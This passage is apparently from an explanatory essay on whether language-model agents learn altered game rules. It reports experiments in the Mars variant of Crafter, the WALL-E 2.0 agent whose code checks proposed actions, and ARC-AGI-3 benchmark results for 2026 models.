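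Having GPT-4 write down rules helped, but many of them were wrong. After five games, the rule library of Induction from Reflection covered about 28% of the world's true rules, and at most 68% of its rules were correct, with GPT-4 itself as the judge. Dependency rules were harder to work out than terrain or survival rules. Tang and colleagues found two causes in the records. GPT-4 didn't try to mine diamond blocks by hand because it assumed this takes an iron pickaxe, so it couldn't discover that they yield coal. When it did mine one by accident and received coal, it wrote a rule that mining a diamond block yields a diamond.

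That mistake is among the clearest cases of recitation in these experiments, because the model had the observation and used the remembered fact instead. GPT-4 Turbo made almost no such mistakes with ADAM's records, which isolated one action at a time. In Mars, the model had to find the relevant change in a long record full of movement and fighting.

### Telling the agent the rules

To separate wrong beliefs from bad planning, Tang and colleagues wrote the world's true rules into ReAct's prompt. They report the result for the ordinary game and for the world where both survival rules and dependencies change.

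| World | Score without rules | Score with rules | Reward without rules | Reward with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 8.0% | 11.6% | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Changed survival rules and dependencies | 1.3% | 9.2% | 1.5 | 4.9 |

The score is an average over the 22 achievements that gives extra weight to rare ones. If *s* is the percentage of games in which the agent unlocks a given achievement, the software takes ln(1 + *s*) for each, averages these values, and undoes the logarithm. Raising an achievement from 1% to 5% therefore adds almost twice as much to the average of the logarithms as raising one from 50% to 90%.

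ReAct's score rose sevenfold with a list of the altered rules, so GPT-4 could use supplied facts that contradicted what it remembered. A model that could only recite Crafter's usual rules would have gained nothing from the list. This is the best evidence from Mars for planning from supplied facts, and it agrees with ADAM's success once that agent had a correct graph.

The agent given the rules made up about three quarters of the difference in score between the two worlds, but only about half of the difference in reward. This is probably partly because diamonds are easy to get in the altered world, where trees drop one about half the time. A diamond is the hardest item to get in ordinary Crafter, so the score gives it great weight. An agent that scored 7.5% without ever finding a diamond would score 9.2% if it found one in half of its games. The reward counts every achievement equally, so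 it is the safer figure here. It suggests that the agent given the rules unlocked about five achievements, against about eight in the ordinary game.

The altered world also has dangers that have little to do with gathering. Drinking lava relieves thirst and drinking water makes it worse, and a character can do either only while carrying a sapling. Tang and colleagues describe an agent that hadn't been given the rules and, nearly dead of thirst, kept trying to drink from a lake without working out why nothing happened. Giving the agent the rules may have raised its reward partly by keeping the character alive. Fetching a sapling in order to drink would be an instrumental subgoal that no Minecraft guide recommends, so counting how often the agent did this would be more informative than either reward total.

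ReAct's short memory is another reason for caution. The agent could see at most its last ten steps, so anything it learned from a failure soon disappeared from its prompt, while the stated rules stayed there. The gain from stating the rules therefore combines the effect of preventing forgetting with the effect of correcting wrong beliefs.

The remaining gap could mean that GPT-4 kept slipping back to the rules it remembered. Agents made such slips in the worlds where they had to discover the rules for themselves. One correctly noted that a table takes two diamonds, then wrote a new plan that began by gathering wood for the table. Another described its coal as good material for a furnace in a world where coal makes tables. The altered world may also be harder to play. DreamerV3 scored 17% lower there than in ordinary Crafter, while ReAct with the rules scored 38% lower, so difficulty probably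 explains only part of the gap. The comparison is rough because DreamerV3 was trained, while ReAct was given a list of rules to read.

Tang and colleagues also ran ReAct with the ordinary Crafter rules in its prompt, whatever the world's actual rules. This changed the reward by less than a point in most worlds, but cut it from 5.0 to 1.8 in the world with changed dependencies. GPT-4 had the same memory of the game with either prompt, so the written rules did harm that memory alone did not. This makes it more likely that the misleading error messages in Yu and Lu's altered Minecraft caused much of Voyager's slowdown.

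### Software that enforces the rules

If a model slips back to old rules after reading new ones, software can check each action before the agent performs it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, built an agent of this kind. It works in a loop:

1. Before an action, a language model predicts whether it will succeed.
2. The software compares these predictions with what happened in the game. The model then writes general rules, a graph of what each item requires, and a map of where things are.
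3. The model translates all of this into short Python functions. The software keeps the set of functions that corrects the most wrong predictions.
4. When the agent proposes its next action, the functions check it. If they predict failure, the agent receives the reason and a suggestion, and proposes something else.

Averaged over ordinary Crafter and the seven Mars worlds, WALL-E 2.0 earned a reward of 6.7, compared with 5.5 for Induction from Reflection and 4.2 for Skill Library. It learned from about 5,600 steps, while DreamerV3 used a million. Most of the improvement came from worlds with a single change, especially the one with changed survival rules, where it earned 13.8. With changed dependencies, it earned 6.4 and Induction from Reflection earned 5.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with nine runs. With survival rules and dependencies both changed, it earned 3.2,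 slightly less than Induction from Reflection and well below the 4.9 that ReAct earned when given the true rules.

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues is relevant to the slips. The agent earned 3.6 on average without the learned rules, 5.5 with the rules in its prompt, and 6.7 when functions checked each proposed action instead. Such a check would help a model that reads a correct rule and then ignores it. Zhou and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the rules depend heavily on details of the current situation and code applies such rules more reliably. In either case, some of the agent's consistency comes from software its designers wrote, as with the backward search in *Ghost in the Minecraft*.

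### Games without instructions

All the Mars results from known language models date from the GPT-4 era, except a few runs with the small Llama 3.1 8B. A newer test replaces the familiar game with hundreds of original ones. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC series of reasoning tests, describes turn-based games with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. A player has to find out how each game works and what counts as winning, then apply those lessons to harder levels.

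When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored 0.26%. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline came from members of the general public, who saw each game once and had one attempt. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The models of early 2026 did very poorly in games they knew nothing about, even though they could describe Minecraft's progression fluently.

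Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The highest scores depend on how much a model can remember. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. A second setup uses the developer's own tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the second. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came from the second setup.

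The gap between the setups strengthens the doubt about ReAct in Mars. If a 2026 model loses more than a third of its score when it can keep only its own notes, a 2024 model that had access to only the last ten steps was at a severe disadvantage in learning rules, regardless of what it had learned about Minecraft in training.

GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It reduced each game to a shorthand for where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. In a separate test, it could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to navigate the maze, added rules for combat, then modelled the patrols, and used another script to check its predictions against what it observed. WALL-E 2.0's designers had to build that cycle of predicting, comparing and correcting into their software. In the setup with preserved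 reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

As with the invented game GemForge, high scores here are strong evidence that recent models can learn rules by playing and plan from them, but not that they can give up recipes they already believe. A model could do very well on these games and still gather wood when the rules call for diamonds, because it has prior beliefs about tables but not about abstract coloured shapes. The games also have fixed goals to discover, so they don't show which materials a model would gather for a goal of its own. In the Mars world where tables are made from diamonds, GPT-6.2 Astra would face both old beliefs and new evidence, and its first few actions after failing to chop a tree would be the most informative.
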